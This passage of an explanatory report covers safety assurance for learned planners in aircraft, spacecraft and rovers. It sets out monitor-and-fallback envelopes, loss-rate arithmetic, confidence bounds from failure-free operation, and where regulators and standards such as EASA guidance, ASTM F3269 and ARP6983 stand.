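If one claim lacks support, the reviewer can often approve less than the team requested. For example, if the battery cannot power a retreat in shadow, the reviewer can approve docking only in sunlight.

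*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) outlines an assurance argument for an aircraft that steers itself along taxiways and runways. Its learned component, a perception model, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance from satellite navigation, line detection in images, and an inertial sensor. The software uses the monitor with the highest confidence to decide whether to let the aircraft continue, slow it or stop it. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace tested this with a deliberately poor network, trained only on morning images and run at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

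The argument relies on several different monitors and on a proof that the software choosing among monitors and responses is correct. A reviewer should question how independent the monitors are. The satellite monitor can reset its position from the line detector, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates, so one bad line detection could spread to all three.

### Adding up the risk

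The argument also needs numbers. As an illustration, suppose the planner makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 1 error in 1,000, and the fallback fails 1 time in 100. The vehicle is lost if the monitor misses the error, or if it catches the error and the fallback fails:

0.001 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011 losses per hour

That is 1.1 losses per 100,000 hours, or about one every ten years of continuous operation. The envelope reduces the loss rate to about one-ninetieth of the rate with the planner alone.

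Now suppose that 1% of the planner's errors come from a fault that also blinds the monitor, such as a bad reading from a shared sensor. The monitor misses all of those:

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01099) ≈ 0.000021 losses per hour

The rate nearly doubles. The next table shows how much each improvement would help.

| Improvement | Losses per 100,000 hours, no shared fault | With the 1% shared fault |
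|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Monitor misses ten times fewer errors | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Fallback fails ten times less often | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Planner errs ten times less often | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When there is no shared fault, the fallback causes most of the losses, so a better monitor barely helps. With the shared fault, even a better fallback cannot bring the loss rate below 1 in 100,000 hours. A team that reports only its monitor's detection rate therefore omits the most important figures here, which are how often the fallback fails and how often the shared fault occurs.

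These calculations also leave out false trips, each of which switches control to a fallback that can fail. If there are 8.6 false trips a day and the fallback fails once per 100 trips, the vehicle would be lost about every 12 days, compared with about every 42 days for the planner with no monitor. With these figures, the envelope does more harm than good if it trips falsely more than about once every ten hours. The comparison is pessimistic, because a fallback that starts well inside the limits should fail less often than one that starts at the edge. A reviewer should still ask for the fallback's failure rate after both true and false trips.

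### What failure-free operation proves

Perseverance's search-based Onboard Planner has run for about 700 Martian days. Suppose a given failure has the same chance p of happening each day, whatever happened on other days. The chance of 700 days without it is then (1 − p)⁷⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.43%. If the true rate were higher, 700 days without the failure would occur less than 5% of the time, so engineers would say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.43% a day.

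That still allows one failure every 234 days, or about three in the next 700. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One failure in the 700 days would raise the bound to about 0.68%.

The same calculation shows how much testing the illustrative figures would need, if no test failed.

| Figure to support with 95% confidence | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| The planner errs dangerously at most once in 1,000 hours | About 3,000 hours, or 125 days |
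| The monitor misses at most 1 error in 1,000 | About 3,000 errors |
| The fallback fails at most 1 time in 100 | 299 trips |
| At most 1% of the planner's errors also blind the monitor | 299 errors, which take 34 years to occur naturally |
| At most 1.1 losses in 100,000 hours overall | About 273,000 hours, or 31 years |

A team can test the planner, monitor and fallback separately in a reasonable time, especially in simulation. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if their failures are independent, and the team cannot show that by waiting for failures to occur. Simulation can produce 299 planner errors much sooner, but it includes only the shared faults that its developers thought of. The reviewer therefore has to judge independence mainly from the design.

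### Changes that weaken the record

The 0.43% bound applies only to days like the 700 already flown. If the team replaced the software on day 600, the new version has flown for only 100 days, and the bound for that version alone is 3% a day. The earlier days still provide some evidence about the new version if the change was small and engineers can show which functions it did not affect.

New terrain has a similar effect. If a rover spent 630 of its days on firm ground and 70 on sand, the evidence for a long drive across a dune field would come from the 70 days on sand, which support a bound of only 4.2% a day.

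Retraining is harder to assess than an ordinary update because it can change every weight in the network. Engineers can compare the old and new networks' decisions on recorded inputs, but they also need new closed-loop tests. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in how operators use them. Zheng and colleagues recommend assigning version numbers to a learned component's specifications and revising them along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions.

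The days may also depend on one another. The Onboard Planner's 700 days came from about 400 plans. If a failure depends on the plan, there have been only about 400 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is about 0.75% per plan.

### What ASTM and NASA ask for

The standard closest to this problem is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM International. The 2017 edition covered uncrewed aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems with complex functions more generally. Brat and Pai compare several of its requirements with their own recommendations for NASA:

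- Engineers develop each part of the envelope to the level of assurance that the safety analysis calls for.
- The monitor receives only inputs that another function has checked.
- The fallback is ready at the moment the monitor selects it.
- Exactly one source of commands is in control at any time.
- The design deals with delays, sudden changes and instability when control switches.

NASA's guidance, which Brat and Pai describe as preliminary, is consistent with most of this. It rests on four principles. The envelope must be highly trusted. The effort to assure it must match the worst outcome it is meant to prevent. It must be assured to at least the same level as the planner. The planner must still be assured, even with an envelope in place.

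The two documents differ most on the last principle. F3269 supports using runtime assurance around functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance, but it also tells designers not to use an envelope to make up for a badly designed function. Brat and Pai reply that engineers need the usual assurance work to find out whether the function is badly designed.

### Where the regulators stand

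EASA has gone furthest towards formal rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed public comments in March 2026, but had not responded by September. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it will at first limit how critical an AI system may be. It will not allow safety-related systems to learn during operation, and developers will have to control and document every model update.

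A planner that acts while nobody can intervene would fall under EASA's Level 3 (advanced automation). EASA (2026) extended its technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning only in June, in a draft concept paper open for comment until 12 August. In the previous issue, from 2024, EASA already asked developers to monitor a learned component's operating conditions and detect out-of-distribution inputs.

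The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also concluded that traditional design assurance is not enough, according to its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. It sets no dates, whereas EASA's roadmap forecasts fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). A research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

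Both regulators have contributed to discussions of a joint standard from two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

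Even once published, the first issue will not cover most of the planners discussed here. It is limited to supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and to models that stay fixed in use. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps in June 2027. The first issue also goes no higher than assurance level C on aviation's scale from A to E, where A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

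None of these documents governs a satellite in orbit or a rover on Mars, so a space mission's reviewers have to decide how much of them to adopt. The Keck Institute for Space Studies at Caltech held a symposium in October 2026 to start work on a new approach to assurance. The programme of its short course, *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, included a JPL talk on the limits of current verification methods and the difficulty of assuring more intelligent systems.

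### Whether the planner can meet a lower standard

Cofer argues for relying on the envelope. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They test each requirement, then look for code that the tests never ran. This method reveals little about a neural network, because almost any input runs most of its code and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. In Cofer's view, the network may still behave unexpectedly, but the monitor and backup keep that behavior from affecting safety.

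This would also make improvements much easier. According to Cofer, the 2017 edition of F3269 aimed to get the FAA to accept the monitor and architecture as sufficient, so that developers could change the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle. A team could then retrain its planner every month. Similarly, EASA accepts that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

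However, a safety envelope rarely verifies a planner's output that fully. It checks for the hazards on its list, and the planner may be the only protection against any others. If 5% of the planner's dangerous errors involve hazards that no limit covers, the illustrative loss rate rises from 1.1 to 6 in 100,000 hours. Better checks on known hazards would prevent almost none of the added losses. Brat and Pai therefore regard assurance of the planner as defence in depth. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further in Halldale's article and wants AI on aircraft to meet the same standards as any other system.

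With the same envelope, a planner that makes one dangerous error an hour would lose the vehicle about every 91 hours. Frequently tripping the safety limits can also end a mission without harming the vehicle. Brat and Pai deliberately limit their recommendations to safety, so a mission that followed all of them would still need separate evidence that the planner can do its job.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can make a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for the docking craft, because a short formula gives its stopping distance. This is much less clear for a rover crossing sand, because recognising loose sand in advance may take another learned model. The envelope can therefore justify a lower standard for only some of a planner's decisions.

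A sensible compromise is to relax the rules on how developers build the planner but still require them to measure how often it errs. Even if they can't explain why each weight has its value, they can run the planner in closed loop for 3,000 simulated hours, count its errors and how often it trips the safety limits, and check the simulation against flight data. Where no independent check covers a serious hazard, there should be stronger evidence that the planner itself is reliable, or people should keep making the decision.

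Aviation already allows components of one system to meet unequal standards. Under the system-development guideline ARP4754, when a catastrophe would require two independent components to fail, one can meet level A and the other a lower level, though not below C. This arrangement would suit a learned planner inside a well-proven envelope, provided the two are independent.

The reviewer could also approve retraining in advance if each new network must pass the same tests and trip the monitor no more often than the old one. Most of the evidence for the limits and the fallback would still apply, but the team would have to measure the monitor's miss rate again, because a new network may make kinds of errors the old one didn't.
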